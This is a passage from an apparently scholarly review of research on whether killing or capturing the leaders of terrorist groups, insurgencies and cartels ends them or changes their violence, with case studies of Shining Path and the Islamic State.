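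The negative gaps all depend on the doubtful benchmark. Among the decapitated groups, small, young ones collapse more readily than large, old ones, and this finding does not depend on the benchmark because it only compares decapitated groups with each other.

### Price's estimate of the death rate

Price collected data on 207 groups from 65 countries that were active between 1970 and 2008. Governments had killed or captured the top leaders of 131 of them, some more than once, in 204 incidents. Of those 131 groups, 93 (71%) had ended by 2008, compared with 44 of the other 76 (58%). The article gives a slightly lower total of ended groups elsewhere, so these shares may be a few points off. Still, in this crude comparison, groups that lost a leader ended more often than the others, which is the opposite of Jordan's result.

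Price relied mainly on Cox models, a standard method in medical research. A Cox model estimates how much each factor multiplies the hazard when the others stay the same. The researcher doesn't have to assume how the hazard itself changes over time. Price controlled for each group's size, ideology, allies and rivals, and the wealth and political system of the state it fought.

Nobody knows how long losing a leader affects a group, so Price tried three assumptions: that the effect lasts for the rest of the group's life, for two years, or only for the year of the loss. Under all three, groups that lost a leader had a clearly higher hazard of ending, 3.6 to 6.7 times that of other groups. But only 40 of the 131 groups that lost a leader ended within two years of the loss.

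Price found no measurable difference between killing leaders, capturing them, and capturing leaders who later died in custody or were executed. All three raised the hazard of the group ending, but their ranking varied between models and the differences were small enough to be due to chance. Jordan's 2009 study, as reported in the Wilson Quarterly (2010), found that arresting second-tier leaders worked better than killing them, perhaps because prisoners give up information or because an arrest creates no martyr.

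#### How the effect fades

In one model, Price let the effect shrink over time. The hazard of a decapitated group was that of any other group multiplied by

e^(2.17 − 0.073t)

where e is about 2.718 and t is a number of years. The multiplier is 8.8 when t is 0, 4.2 when t is 10 and 2.0 when t is 20. Price says that the effect may disappear after about 20 years, but by this formula the hazard is still doubled then, and the multiplier doesn't reach 1 until nearly 30. The claim presumably reflects the uncertainty of the estimate.

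The meaning of t is also unclear. A footnote defines it as the years since the group lost its leader, but the main text, the advice to governments and the Belfer Center brief all treat it as the group's age. If t is age, a government should target the leaders of young groups and spend its money differently on old ones. If t is time since the loss, the effect of losing a leader fades in any group, and Price's evidence for striking early is much weaker.

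#### Religious groups

Price and Jordan seem to disagree most about religious groups, which Jordan found especially hard to destroy. Price writes that after losing a leader, religious groups were almost five times as likely as nationalist groups to end. But in Price's table, 47% of the religious groups that lost a leader ended, compared with 64% of the nationalist ones.

The figure makes more sense as a comparison of how much losing a leader raised each type of group's hazard. Price estimated that religious groups ordinarily had a hazard about 77% lower than nationalist groups. If losing a leader multiplied religious groups' hazard by almost five times as much as it did nationalist groups', the two types would have roughly the same hazard after a loss (0.23 × 5 is 1.15). Jordan would then be right that religious groups are durable, even if Price is also right that losing a leader raises their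 hazard more. They would still disagree about whether the loss shortens a religious group's life at all.

#### Whether the leader's removal is the cause

Price also looked at leaders who left in other ways. In the year of the change, the hazard was 7.2 times as high after a decapitation, 5.8 times after the group threw its leader out and 4.7 times after a resignation. The differences could again be due to chance. Price suggests that governments that don't want to kill anyone could provoke a split inside the group instead.

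The same numbers also fit a less encouraging explanation, in which a group's decline leads to the loss of its leader as well as the other way round. Members of a failing group quarrel, and its leader may resign because the cause is lost. A group that is falling apart also has more informers and fewer safe houses, so its leader is easier to catch. Some of the apparent effect of decapitation may therefore be due to decline that had already begun.

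To check for this, Price looked at groups whose leaders died of illness or in accidents, since no government chose the timing of those deaths. These groups were 2.5 times as likely to end as others. This is the best evidence in the article that losing a leader in itself harms a group, but it rests on very few deaths (the article gives both 11 and 16), and a difference this large would turn up by chance about 7% of the time. None of these groups ended in the year their leader died.

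### Why Jordan and Price disagree

Price argues that Jordan set too high a standard by judging decapitation on whether a group collapses within two years, since nobody expects a single measure to end terrorism.

In *Article Review 15*, a review of Price's and Johnston's articles, Jordan (2012) replied that the problem lies with the other 70% of decapitated groups, because if a group declines ten years after losing its leader, something else may have caused the decline. She called Price's work one of the richest studies of the subject but said its theory does not explain why some terrorist groups are more fragile than others. She noted that her data also showed decapitation had little effect on groups more than 20 years old.

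Jordan's objection is good against the model in which the effect never ends, but weaker against the models that limited the effect to one or two years, because Price still found a higher hazard in those. So the time allowed for the effect cannot explain the whole gap. The use of hazard rates instead of shares and the choice of which leaders to count probably each explain more of it.

Price counted only top leaders, arguing that public sources contain too little information about anyone lower. Jordan also counted the level below. Her later dataset, described in *Leadership Decapitation*, has 1,276 killings and arrests between 1970 and 2016. *Leadership Targeting* (Tankel, Whiteside and colleagues, 2021) puts the number of groups at 180. That is about seven incidents per group, compared with fewer than two per group that lost a leader in Price's data. Miller's 2023 review of Jordan's book,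 also titled *Leadership Decapitation*, reports Jordan's finding that removing the top leader reduces a group's activity more than removing people just below. Combining the two ranks would therefore understate the effect of removing top leaders. But governments mostly kill and arrest people below the top, so Jordan's average may better describe what their campaigns achieve.

The book is more cautious than the 2009 study, which concluded that decapitated groups collapse less often than others. In the book, Jordan finds no statistically significant effect on survival, meaning none that she could distinguish from chance. She still finds that large, old, Islamist and separatist groups withstand the loss of a leader best, and that the most active groups become more active afterward. Within a year of losing a leader, Islamist groups were 2.87 times as likely as others to resume their attacks. Jordan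 and Price agree that groups decline faster in richer countries, which can spend more on police and intelligence and so can act against a group in ways other than removing its leader.

The rules for including groups also differ. Price included a group if it had made at least four attacks, at least one of them deadly, or if a major power had put it on a terrorism list. This rule excludes groups like Germany's Autonomous Decorators, whose only recorded attack was throwing bags of paint at the Interior Ministry. It also excludes any group that lost its founder after two bombings and never acted again, even though that would be the clearest success for decapitation. Jordan included insurgencies that attack civilians, some of which hold territory.

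The rules for which groups to count strongly affect how durable terrorist groups look. Price estimated that groups last 16 years on average. The political scientist David Rapoport had written that perhaps 90% last less than a year, which may be right if the count includes every group that ever announced itself.

### Whether the effect depends on the group's structure

Neither dataset reveals much about whether a group without a strong center is safer. Price believed that outsiders often cannot verify how a secret group is organized, and recorded only whether it had one leader or several. Rowlands and Kilberg made the attempt. They sorted more than 300 groups into four structures according to the kind of leadership and how far members specialized:

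- A market has no formal leadership and is highly decentralized. Their example is the Earth Liberation Front, a radical environmental movement.
- An all-channel group is flat, and its members are densely connected with each other. The Weather Underground, an American left-wing group of the 1970s, was one.
- A hub-and-spoke group has a clear leadership but relies on local commanders. They put al-Qaeda here.
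- A bureaucracy has ranks and specialized departments like an army's, as the Palestine Liberation Organization did.

They then analyzed 249 groups that had attempted at least ten attacks between 1970 and 2007, 170 of which ended in that period. Markets and all-channel groups had a yearly chance of ending nearly five percentage points higher than the two centralized kinds, a large difference given that the average for all groups was 4.5%. The difference held after allowing for size, ideology and recent activity.

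Groups without much of a center were thus less durable even when nobody removed a leader. This can be true even if, as Jordan claims in her review, groups that were already decentralized withstand the loss of a leader better. A loose group may be little affected when the police arrest its most prominent member and still fall apart two years later because nobody recruits, raises money or settles quarrels. A lack of supporters could also explain both the loose structure and the short life, if groups with few supporters cannot build anything more elaborate.

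#### Endings

Rowlands and Kilberg found no strong link between losing a leader and ending, whatever a group's structure. In the two years after losing a leader, groups were slightly less likely to end than at other times, except for groups structured as markets, where the researchers had expected the least effect. Groups that lost both a leader and a senior commander within two years ended at a rate of 8.3% a year, but there were too few such cases to rule out chance. The only significant result was that groups were 32% more likely to end in the year after a senior member was captured. In a simpler test, this result appeared only for all-channel groups, and it came entirely from one of them, the United Self-Defense Forces of Colombia, a paramilitary organization that stopped its attacks in 2006.

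This is weaker evidence against decapitation than it may seem. If 50 groups lose a leader and 4.5% of groups end in a normal year, two or three of the 50 would end anyway. Even if decapitation doubled that number, the difference would be hard to tell from luck. The model also controls for a fall in attacks over the previous three years, which predicts a group's end. If losing a leader first reduces attacks and later kills the group, the estimated effect of losing the leader leaves out part of the damage.

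#### Attacks

Groups attack far more often than they end, so a change in attacks is easier to detect. Across all structures, groups that had lost a leader in the previous two years made about 62% as many attacks as they otherwise would have. This result was only marginally significant, and losses from more than two years earlier made no difference. The table shows how the effect varied with group structure.

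| Structure | Attacks after losing a leader | Attacks after losing a senior commander |
|---|---|---|
| Market | No significant change after capture or killing | No significant change |
| All-channel | 2.8 times as many in the year after a killing; no significant change after a capture | Down almost 60% in the year after a capture; about double after a killing |
| Hub-and-spoke | Down after capture, killing or exile, by almost 90% in some cases | Fewer in the second year after a capture, but only marginally significant |
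| Bureaucracy | No significant change after a capture | Almost double after a capture; down almost 50% in the year after a killing, then up more than 40% |

The hub-and-spoke groups fit the theory best because they meet both of Price's conditions. Their leaders coordinate the local commanders, and the groups lack a chain of promotion that would quickly supply a replacement. Simpler comparisons of the years before and after a loss gave similar results. Hub-and-spoke groups carried out fewer attacks afterward, including fewer on well-defended targets, which require more planning. Peru's Shining Path accounted for much of the drop in attacks, but the result held when Rowlands and Kilberg excluded it.

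A bureaucracy can promote a replacement when its leader is captured. Rowlands and Kilberg suggest that attacks may rise after the loss of a senior commander partly because rivals compete for the job. They suspect that killings in flat, all-channel groups provoke reprisals without greatly reducing the group's ability to attack. If so, capture would be the better choice against these groups, although Price found no general difference between the two methods.

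Markets hardly reacted to the loss of a leader, but they were also less active to begin with, carrying out about 64% as many attacks as the centralized groups. Their attacks were the hardest to predict. The model explained 11% of the variation in attacks by markets, compared with 43% to 72% for the other structures.

These detailed results should be read with caution. With four structures, two ranks, four ways of losing someone and two time lags, there are 64 possible effects to test, though Rowlands and Kilberg had to drop some for lack of data. At the usual standard of significance, about three of the 64 would look real by chance alone. They also warn that one or two extreme events may have produced some of the results. One finding looks suspicious for this reason. After a market's leader died of natural causes or in an accident, its attacks fell to practically zero for a year. It is hard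 to see why such a death would nearly stop the attacks of a group that carries on as before when the police arrest or kill its leader.

### What the data cannot show

Governments concentrate on dangerous groups, which are often the hardest to destroy, and this makes decapitation look less effective than it is. They also succeed more easily against groups that are already collapsing, which makes it look more effective. Nobody knows which bias is larger, and the answer may differ between Jordan's data and Price's. Leaders' arrests also tend to come in the middle of wider campaigns, with dozens of other arrests and seizures of money and weapons. Controlling for a country's wealth accounts for these factors only very roughly.

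Johnston argues that the design of nearly all earlier studies makes it hard to draw credible conclusions about the effects of decapitation. Price compares groups that lost a leader with groups that didn't, which is better than studying only the first kind. But a group may have kept its leader because no government bothered to attack it, or because the leader was unusually good at hiding. A leader who can stay hidden for 20 years may also be good at keeping a group together.

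The evidence is thinnest on movements that never had a center. Price defined a terrorist group as having more than one member, which excluded lone attackers such as Timothy McVeigh, who bombed a federal building in Oklahoma City in 1995. All these studies also depend on attributing attacks to a named group. Price notes that the Global Terrorism Database, the main public record, attributes 36% of its attacks to unknown groups. Ordinary organizations that didn't claim responsibility probably carried out some of those attacks, but attacks by unconnected cells and individuals would also fall into this category.

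The groups that Rowlands and Kilberg classify as markets are the closest to a leaderless movement in any of the datasets. Yet the researchers recorded lost leaders for some of them, so these groups had at least one person whom an outsider could take for a leader. It is also hard to tell when such groups have ended. Price counts a group as ended after two years without an attack, which is reasonable for an organization with members and a treasury. For the Earth Liberation Front, two quiet years may mean only that nobody has used the name, and anyone who shares the cause can use it again later.

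## Studies of failed attempts and of violence after a leader's removal

Survival statistics do not show whether losing a leader destroys groups or whether groups that are already failing lose their leaders. Researchers can test this by comparing groups whose leaders a government killed or caught with groups whose leaders narrowly escaped. If the escapes were due to luck, the two sets of groups were alike beforehand, and any later difference between them comes from what happened to the leader.

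### Comparing hits with misses

In *Hit or Miss?*, Jones and Olken made this comparison for national leaders, using assassination attempts from 1875 to 2004. Attempts presumably come more often in times of unrest, when a country might change anyway, so comparing countries that had an assassination with countries that had none would be misleading. Comparing successful attempts with failed ones reduces this problem, because the failed attempts also happened in troubled times. Jones and Olken found that killing an autocrat led, on average, to a lasting move toward democracy, and that assassinations changed the intensity of small conflicts.

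Luck also plays a part in hunts for rebel leaders. Johnston describes how American agents entered the Mexican rebel Pancho Villa's camp during the 1916 expedition and poisoned his coffee. Villa reportedly drank at least half of it and was only slightly ill. During the first Chechen war, Russian agents allegedly hid explosives in a car that was due to take the Chechen leader Dzhokhar Dudayev to a conference, but his plans changed and he rode with another driver. Neither escape had much to do with the rebels' strength, and the study's design depends on escapes of this kind.

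### What followed the removal of insurgent leaders

Johnston searched news reports for attempts to kill or capture the top leaders of insurgent groups. He found 118 attempts in a sample of 90 campaigns from 1975 to 2003, and 46 of the attempts (39%) removed the leader. He left out rumored plots and operations in which the leader escaped before the attack, because escaping after a warning depends on informants rather than luck.

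The estimated effect is the average outcome in years when a government removed a leader, minus the average in years when it tried and failed. Johnston measured whether the war ended that year, whether the government won it, how many people died, and how many attacks the insurgents made. The table converts his estimates for deaths and attacks into percentages.

| Outcome | Basic estimate | Adjusted for method and region | Also adjusted for the previous year's level |
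|---|---|---|---|
| War ends that year | +27 percentage points | +26 points | |
| Government wins that year | +32 points | +31 points | |
| Deaths | −54%, not significant | −86% | −81% |
| Attacks | +24%, not significant | −52% | −81% |

In an average year, about 9% of the wars ended and the government won about 5%. Removing a leader therefore made a war several times as likely to end that year, but well over half of the wars still continued past it. Johnston warns that decapitation does not reliably end a war.

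The results for war endings and victories are more convincing than those for deaths and attacks, because they hardly change when Johnston adjusts for the method of the attempt and the region. If chance decides who survives, adjustments should make an estimate more precise without changing it much. But the estimate for attacks changes from a slight rise to a fall of half. (Johnston's text describes the unadjusted estimate as a small fall, but his table shows a rise.) The death total also combines soldiers, civilians and insurgents, so readers can't tell from a lower total whether the insurgents killed fewer civilians.

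Johnston found no clear difference between communist insurgencies and others, or between separatists and groups that wanted to take over the whole country. His data included only ten removals of Islamist leaders, too few to tell whether those groups differ from the rest. Removing the leader raised the chance of victory by 46 percentage points in campaigns more than ten years old, compared with 28 in younger ones. This conflicts with Jordan's finding that old groups withstand decapitation best. However, Johnston's result rests on only 27 observations, and an old war can involve a young group.

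In Johnston's study, killing a leader raised the government's chance of victory by about 37 percentage points, while capturing one raised it by about 7, an increase that could be due to chance. Price found no measurable difference between killing and capturing. Part of the difference in Johnston's results may come from wars that were almost over, because leaders often die when an army overruns their last camp.

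### Did luck decide?

Johnston tested his assumption by comparing successful and failed attempts on six characteristics of the state and the battlefield, including wealth, democracy, the size of the army and the distance from the capital. Only population differed noticeably. Countries where attempts succeeded had about twice as many people, a difference that chance alone would produce about 7% of the time.

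This eases concerns about geography and wealth, but none of the six characteristics measures how the war was going. That matters because the leaders of losing groups are easier to catch. Johnston's list of removed leaders includes Velupillai Prabhakaran, the head of Sri Lanka's Tamil Tigers, but his death in 2009 was a result of the government's victory, since soldiers killed him while they were taking the last land his movement held.

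Measuring by calendar year makes this problem worse. If a government kills a leader in November, most of that year's deaths happened before the killing, and a quiet year may have made the leader easier to reach.

Success also varied with the method of attack. Raids removed the leader in 64% of cases, shootings in 44%, combat operations in 32% and bombings in 29%. An army that can raid a hideout probably has better intelligence than one that has to plant a bomb, and it may also be better at fighting the rest of the war. Johnston adjusts for method, which partly accounts for these differences between armies.

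The 46 removals are also not all independent of one another. Seven, between 1986 and 1994, were of leaders of Sikh separatist groups in India that were fighting the same government. Another five were of leaders of Algeria's Armed Islamic Group, which survived the loss of four leaders between 1992 and 1994 and lost a fifth in 2002. Even a large average effect may not help predict what happens to a group like that.

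### Whether a near miss changes the group

Even if luck decides whether an attempt succeeds, a failed attempt can have effects of its own. A bomb that kills a leader's neighbors instead of the leader may bring the group recruits. If failed attempts strengthen insurgents, successful ones will look effective by comparison even when they achieve nothing.

Johnston checked this by matching years with attempts to similar years without any. The war was 28 percentage points more likely to end after a successful attempt than in a similar year without one. After a failed attempt, it was one to three points less likely to end, a difference indistinguishable from zero. So the benefit seems to come from the removals, not from failed attempts making things worse. This check is weaker than the main design because governments choose when to strike, and matching can account only for recorded conditions.

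A failed strike can also do some of the same damage as a successful one. Leaders in Pakistan's tribal areas who feared drones stopped using phones, avoided meetings and lost touch with their fighters for months. If a near miss drives a leader into that kind of hiding, the group has partly lost him, and comparing failed strikes with successful ones will understate how much the whole campaign harmed the group.

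### Why a leader may restrain violence

Attacks on civilians often make a government less willing to give a group what it wants. Abrahms gives the example of Japan in *Why Groups Use Terrorism* (Political Violence at a Glance, 2015). After terrorist attacks, the Japanese public rallied behind a push to repeal the constitutional ban on war-making capabilities, so that the country could respond better to threats like the Islamic State.

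Abrahms and Potter argue in *Explaining Terrorism* that the people who attack civilians are often not the people who decide the group's strategy. Economists call it a principal-agent problem when one person (the principal) depends on another (the agent) who wants something different. Here the leader is the principal and the foot soldiers are the agents, who have stronger incentives than the leader to harm civilians.

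Rigterink's *The Wane of Command* (2020) collects several reasons for the difference between leaders and fighters. Leaders have usually been in the group longer and have seen it lose support by killing civilians. Groups also choose fighters for their readiness to use violence, and fighters may gain loot or promotion from an attack that harms the cause. A study of more than 1,300 members of radical groups in the United States found that leaders were less inclined to violence than followers. A leader can hold fighters back only by giving orders and punishing those who disobey.

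Abrahms and Potter compared militant organizations in the Middle East and North Africa and found that those without centralized leadership were more likely to attack civilians. An earlier version, Stam and Potter's *Explaining Violence Against Civilians* (2013), reported a sample of more than a hundred organizations and found that groups whose leaders could not get instructions to their members targeted civilians just as often as groups without leaders. The second result supports the theory better because a leader who cannot reach his fighters is a more direct case of lost control, whereas a group without a central leader may differ from other groups in many ways.

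The comparison alone cannot show which came first, because undisciplined recruits might both attack civilians and disobey a central command. *Explaining Terrorism* therefore adds a case study of the al-Aqsa Martyrs Brigade, a Palestinian group. During the Second Intifada, the uprising that began in 2000, pressure on the group's leadership left low-level members free to attack civilians, which they already had reasons to do.

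*Leadership Matters* (Abrahms and Mierau, 2017) compares successful and failed targeted killings in Afghanistan and Pakistan and in Israel, the West Bank and Gaza. In both regions, successful strikes led groups to shift their violence from military to civilian targets. Abrahms and Mierau tested several explanations and found the most support for the idea that strikes give more power to junior members, who are less reluctant to harm civilians.

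### A closer look at drone strikes in Pakistan

Rigterink objects that Abrahms and Mierau had to treat all the militant groups in the Afghanistan–Pakistan area as one. Abrahms and Mierau's source for the strikes grouped the Afghan and Pakistani Taliban together and stopped reporting failed strikes on leaders in 2012. Strikes also succeeded more often over time, through either better accuracy or luck. In Rigterink's own data, failed strikes date from 2010 on average and successful ones from 2012. If militants were turning toward civilian targets over those years for some other reason, a comparison that ignored time would wrongly attribute that shift to the successful strikes.

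Rigterink tracked 13 separate groups month by month from 2004 to 2015. News reports described 137 strikes on supposed leaders, but an independent project at Stanford University identified the target as a leader in only 45. Fifteen of those 45 strikes killed their target. For each group, Rigterink compared the change in attacks after a strike that killed its target with the change after one that missed, allowing for lasting differences between groups and for trends that affected all of them.

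Groups made more attacks after a hit. Attacks were 48% higher in the second month, 70% higher in the third and 53% higher in the sixth than the average of about seven a month after a miss. The other three months showed no clear change, and the effect disappeared after about seven months. Misses had no detectable effect. In the six months before the strikes, groups that lost a leader had followed similar trends to those whose leader escaped.

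However, the result depends heavily on which groups one counts as al-Qaida. Rigterink included attacks by its branches in Iraq, Yemen, North Africa and elsewhere, because leaders in Pakistan at least tried to control them. By the article's counts, the branches outside South Asia carried out about 98% of the 1,849 attacks. The increase disappears if one counts only al-Qaida's core and its branch in the Indian subcontinent. Attacks may have increased because killing a leader in Pakistan loosened discipline in places like Yemen, which is plausible, or because of unrelated events in Iraq and Yemen.

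Rigterink also tested whether a loss of control over fighters explained the increase. Unclaimed attacks became more common after hits, which would make sense if leaders disown attacks they didn't authorize. Infighting increased, and so did first attacks by small affiliated groups, a rough sign that an organization is splitting. The increase in attacks was larger for al-Qaida and the Afghan Taliban, which had the strongest central control. But these two organizations account for only seven of the 15 hits, and the Taliban for just one.

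The evidence on civilian targets is weaker than it appears. Nearly every attack in the data counts as an attack on a civilian target (an average of 5.06 out of 5.07 per group each month), so the rise in this category repeats the main result. Attacks on private citizens and property, a narrower category, rose by almost half in the third and sixth months. Attacks on military targets rose by 70% to 80% in the second, third and sixth months. This looks more like a general increase in violence than the shift from soldiers to civilians that Abrahms and Mierau report. A loss of restraint is one possible cause.

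### More attacks, but clumsier ones

A group can lose skill at the same time as discipline. *Leadership decapitation: volume and intensity of terrorist attacks*, a thesis at the University of Texas, examined 42,000 attacks by 133 groups over 46 years. After losing a leader, groups made more attacks but killed fewer people in each. The total number of deaths could therefore rise or fall. For example, if a group made 20% more attacks and killed 20% fewer people in each, total deaths would fall by 4%.

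Wilner (2010), in *Targeted Killings in Afghanistan*, found a similar pattern after the killing of four Taliban leaders: success rates, morale and professionalism all fell. A later review by the criminologist Daniel Hepworth adds that the number of attacks rose, but that simpler assaults with small arms replaced suicide bombings and other complicated operations. Rigterink found no such shift from large attacks to small ones in Pakistan. Four killings are too few to be conclusive, particularly as Wilner looked at only the two or three weeks before and after each.

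### Mexican cartels

Some of the most discouraging results come from Mexico, where the government began a campaign against drug cartels and their leaders in 2006. Studies there mostly compare places and months instead of successful and failed attempts. *The Beheading of Criminal Organizations and the Dynamics of Violence in Mexico* (Calderón, Robles and colleagues, 2015) compared municipalities where the state had captured or killed a leader with similar ones where it had not. Removing a leader increased drug-related killings, mostly within the first six months. Homicides in the rest of the population also increased, and that effect lasted longer. Removing a lieutenant increased violence only in municipalities on the transport network.

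Lindo and Padilla-Romo (2018), in *Kingpin Approaches to Fighting Crime and Community Violence*, found a large and lasting rise in homicides in the municipality where a cartel leader was captured, and a smaller rise in other places where the same cartel operated. A gun battle during the arrest could explain the rise in one town, but the rise across the cartel's territory suggests that the organization itself had become unstable. Phillips (2015), in *How Does Leadership Decapitation Affect Violence?*, found that violence tended to fall at first and rise later. The studies therefore disagree about the first months but agree that violence increased after that.

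Subordinates and rivals may fight over a fallen boss's routes, and ordinary criminals may take advantage of the disorder. An insurgency has less to fight over, unless it also lives off smuggling or taxes. The Mexican results are therefore a better guide to groups that control a profitable business than to a small sect with a cause. They also depend on the timing of captures. If the police catch a leader because a cartel war has already broken out and his rivals are informing on him, some of the later killings would have happened without the capture.

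### Retaliation and deterrence

Militants often promise revenge for a dead leader. *Terrorist retaliation?* (Hepworth 2014) examines whether it followed the American killings of four prominent al-Qaida figures: Zarqawi and his successor Abu Ayub al-Masri in Iraq, Osama bin Laden in Pakistan, and Anwar al-Awlaki in Yemen. Al-Qaida and its allies made 152 attacks in the two months before the killings and 153 in the two months after. Deaths per attack fell from 4.16 to 3.01. Hepworth suggests that such groups may already be as motivated as they can be and are limited by money and people, so more anger makes no difference.

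The totals rule out a large wave of revenge across the whole network, since an increase of about a quarter would probably have been distinguishable from chance. The evidence is weaker for the groups that had lost their leader, which made 14 attacks before and 18 after. With numbers this small, only a near doubling would have been distinguishable from chance. Hepworth's two-month window is also short, since the increase in Rigterink's data begins only in the second month, about when the window ends.

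That delay is some evidence against revenge, which would probably come quickly. Rigterink found no significant drop in the time to the next attack and no increase in attacks with American victims. But groups claimed responsibility for more attacks after a hit and attacked more military targets, as a group might if it wanted to prove it was still dangerous. Loss of control and a wish to look strong could both contribute to the violence, in different parts of the same organization.

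Rigterink found no increase in attacks after strikes that killed many civilians, but the comparison is unreliable because the groups hit by those strikes were following a different trend before the strikes. Among the Israeli studies that Hepworth reviews, one found that killing Palestinian militants, mostly would-be bombers and lower-level leaders, appeared to increase recruitment and suicide bombings, and its researchers recommended capturing militants instead. Another found almost no effect.

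Removing one group's leader may deter other groups. PoliSciData's *How Killing One Militant Can Deter Others* summarizes a 2018 study in which Yasutaka Tominaga combined Price's data with records of attacks from 1970 to 2008. When a government captured a group's leader, other groups reduced their operations, especially those allied with that group. Killings, despite the summary's title, had no such effect. Tominaga's explanation is that a capture demonstrates more ability and resolve than a killing from a safe distance. Alternatively, states that can arrest a leader may also be able to put pressure on other groups at the same time.

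The allies might also become less active because they have lost a partner. *Leadership Targeting and Militant Alliance Breakdown* (Blair, Horowitz and Potter, 2022) argues that leaders hold alliances between militant groups together, and finds that removing a leader can break up those alliances. Cooperation makes groups more capable and deadlier, so removing one leader may weaken several organizations even if the removal frightens none of them.

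### How a war can end sooner while violence gets worse

Johnston's results on war endings mainly concern capability, or what a group can do. Abrahms and his co-authors study control, or whether members do what the leader wants. An insurgency that loses its best planner may be unable to hold a province, but its fighters can still shoot people in a market, and nobody is left to forbid it.

Losing a planner should reduce the number of attacks and losing a disciplinarian should increase it, which may be why Johnston's adjusted estimates and Rigterink's have opposite signs. The two studies also differ in that Johnston looked at whole years of guerrilla war, while Rigterink followed terrorist organizations for a few months.

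An average can also hide what happens to the groups that survive. Suppose that 100 insurgencies each make 16 attacks a year, the average in Johnston's data, and that a quarter of the attacks target civilians. Removing their leaders ends 27 of the wars at once, but each of the other 73 groups then makes 30% more attacks and targets civilians in 40% of them. Total attacks fall by about 5%, from 1,600 to 1,518, but attacks on civilians rise by about half, from 400 to 607. Researchers could measure these results correctly and still judge the removals a success or a failure, depending on whether they studied war endings or civilian targeting.

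The importance of a leader's control over a group depends on how he used it. Removing a leader who wanted civilians killed does not remove a restraint on the group's violence. Northeastern University's *Why drone strikes on leaders are a good tactic for fighting ISIS* (2022), which draws on an interview with Abrahms, makes a similar distinction between the Islamic State and other groups. The opposite case is a leader who is about to make a deal. Hakimullah Mehsud, the leader of the Pakistani Taliban, was reportedly ready for peace talks when a drone killed him. The group then split over whether to hold the talks, and its attacks rose sharply.

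## Four cases: Shining Path, the Islamic State, Hezbollah and Iran

Statistical studies record the loss of a leader as a single event, but what an organization loses depends on the work that leader did. One leader plans attacks, while another mostly settles quarrels between commanders or is the only person who knows how to reach them all. Each of these jobs is a function, and a group keeps it after losing the leader if somebody else takes over the work. A group can also lose a function while its leader is alive, if he has to hide and can no longer reach anyone.

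Case histories show this difference better than averages do. The four cases range from Shining Path, an underground party built around one man, to Iran, a state whose constitution sets out how to choose its next leader.

### Shining Path

Police in Lima captured Abimael Guzmán, the founder of the Maoist party Shining Path, on September 12, 1992. *The Sendero File* (1992), a bulletin from the Federation of American Scientists, described him the next month as the party's ideologue, chief strategist and judge of internal disputes, a role that no other member could fill. He had never named a successor.

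The bulletin nevertheless predicted that Shining Path would be resilient. The group had an estimated 5,000 to 10,000 fighters. The arrests had hit the national leadership and the Lima branch hard, but most regional and military commands had escaped, and their commanders were used to making their own tactical decisions. The party also had a written doctrine and an income from the cocaine trade. Guzmán had become more like the chairman of a board than a general in the field. Jordan later used similar strengths to explain why some groups survive decapitation.

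Even so, the war shrank quickly. Political violence killed almost 4,000 people in Peru in 1992 and fewer than 1,700 in 1993, and the toll fell again in 1994. *Terrorism in Peru* (Dory and Théry, 2023) counts 4,935 attacks from 1983 to 1992 and 322 from 1993 to 2019. The average fell from about 494 attacks a year to about 12, with the second average taken over 26 years because the database has no records for 1993. These figures cover every armed group, but Shining Path carried out about three quarters of all the attacks in the database and probably most of those with no known perpetrator.

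Most of the fighters were still free, so at first the party probably lost direction rather than manpower. The bulletin listed rivalries that Guzmán had kept under control. The Ayacucho committee had the most prestige, the Huallaga command controlled the money, and the Lima committee would have to take the blame for his capture. The police had also caught the national coordinator who handled contact with the regional committees, so the regions lost both Guzmán and their link to the top.

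In 1993 Guzmán appealed for peace from prison. By January 1994, according to *Peru*, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program's history of the conflict, the party had split between members who supported him and a faction that fought on under Óscar Ramírez Durand, known as Feliciano. Guzmán could no longer run a war, but many members still let him decide whether they should fight, and the government benefited. Johnston found that killing leaders helped governments more than capturing them did, but in Peru capturing Guzmán probably helped more than killing him would have, because he was alive to call for peace.

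Guzmán had never controlled the party as completely as its propaganda suggested. Regional commanders had disobeyed his orders since the early 1980s, and up to a third of the central committee may have opposed him in 1982. The party therefore split along existing divisions after his arrest.

The party was also losing ground before the police found Guzmán. Dory and Théry show that its attacks shifted from the central highlands toward Lima after 1985. They attribute the shift mainly to peasant patrols and a new army doctrine, which were gradually defeating the party in the countryside where it had begun. If they are right, the party's decline helped lead to his capture, because it had moved many of its most experienced members to Lima, where the police were best at finding them. The party was also weakened by an amnesty law, under which more than 5,000 sympathizers had turned themselves in by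 November 1994. Guzmán's capture presumably made the amnesty more attractive, but nobody can say how many would have accepted it while he was free.

Jordan argues instead, in *The Shining Path*, a chapter of her book, that the group withstood Guzmán's capture in 1992 because it had an organized structure, plenty of local support and a doctrine that no longer depended on him. It became vulnerable later, as its structure and support decayed, and she blames its end more on this decay than on the loss of its leaders. The death toll for 1993 is hard to reconcile with her claim that the group withstood the capture. But the group fought for another seven years, which would count in its favor in a study of survival. *Las operaciones Chavín de Huántar y Cerco* (2026), from the Peruvian army's study center CEEEP, also stresses that the capture did not bring immediate collapse. After the authorities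 caught Feliciano in July 1999, the conflict fell below UCDP's threshold of 25 battle deaths a year.

A remnant of Shining Path survived in the coca-growing valleys. The US State Department's *Patterns of Global Terrorism 2001* (2002) reported 130 domestic terrorist acts in Peru in 2001, a marked increase, mostly in remote drug-trafficking areas. By 2007, a few hundred guerrillas were ambushing patrols and protecting cocaine traffickers. One faction's leader, Artemio, declared the armed struggle over in December 2011, and the government captured him in 2012, but the Quispe Palomino brothers kept fighting elsewhere. The guerrillas still had the weapons and local knowledge they needed to guard drug shipments, and they could do this without a chairman to hold six regional committees to one plan for taking over the country.

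### The Islamic State

Shining Path never agreed on a successor to Guzmán. The group that began as al-Qaeda in Iraq and became the Islamic State has had to replace its top leadership at least six times since 2006.

| Leaders lost | Died | Time until the group named a successor |
|---|---|---|
| Abu Musab al-Zarqawi | June 2006 | Less than a week |
| Abu Omar al-Baghdadi and Abu Ayub al-Masri | April 2010 | About four weeks |
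| Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi | October 2019 | Less than a week |
| Abu Ibrahim al-Qurashi | February 2022 | Five weeks |
| Abu al-Hasan al-Qurashi | October 2022 | About six weeks |
| Abu al-Husayn al-Qurashi | 2023 | Unclear (the group announced the death and the successor together in August) |

In June 2010, the American commander in Iraq said that his forces and their Iraqi partners had killed or captured 34 of the top 42 leaders of the group that became the Islamic State. Four years later, the group captured Mosul, Iraq's second-largest city, and declared a caliphate.

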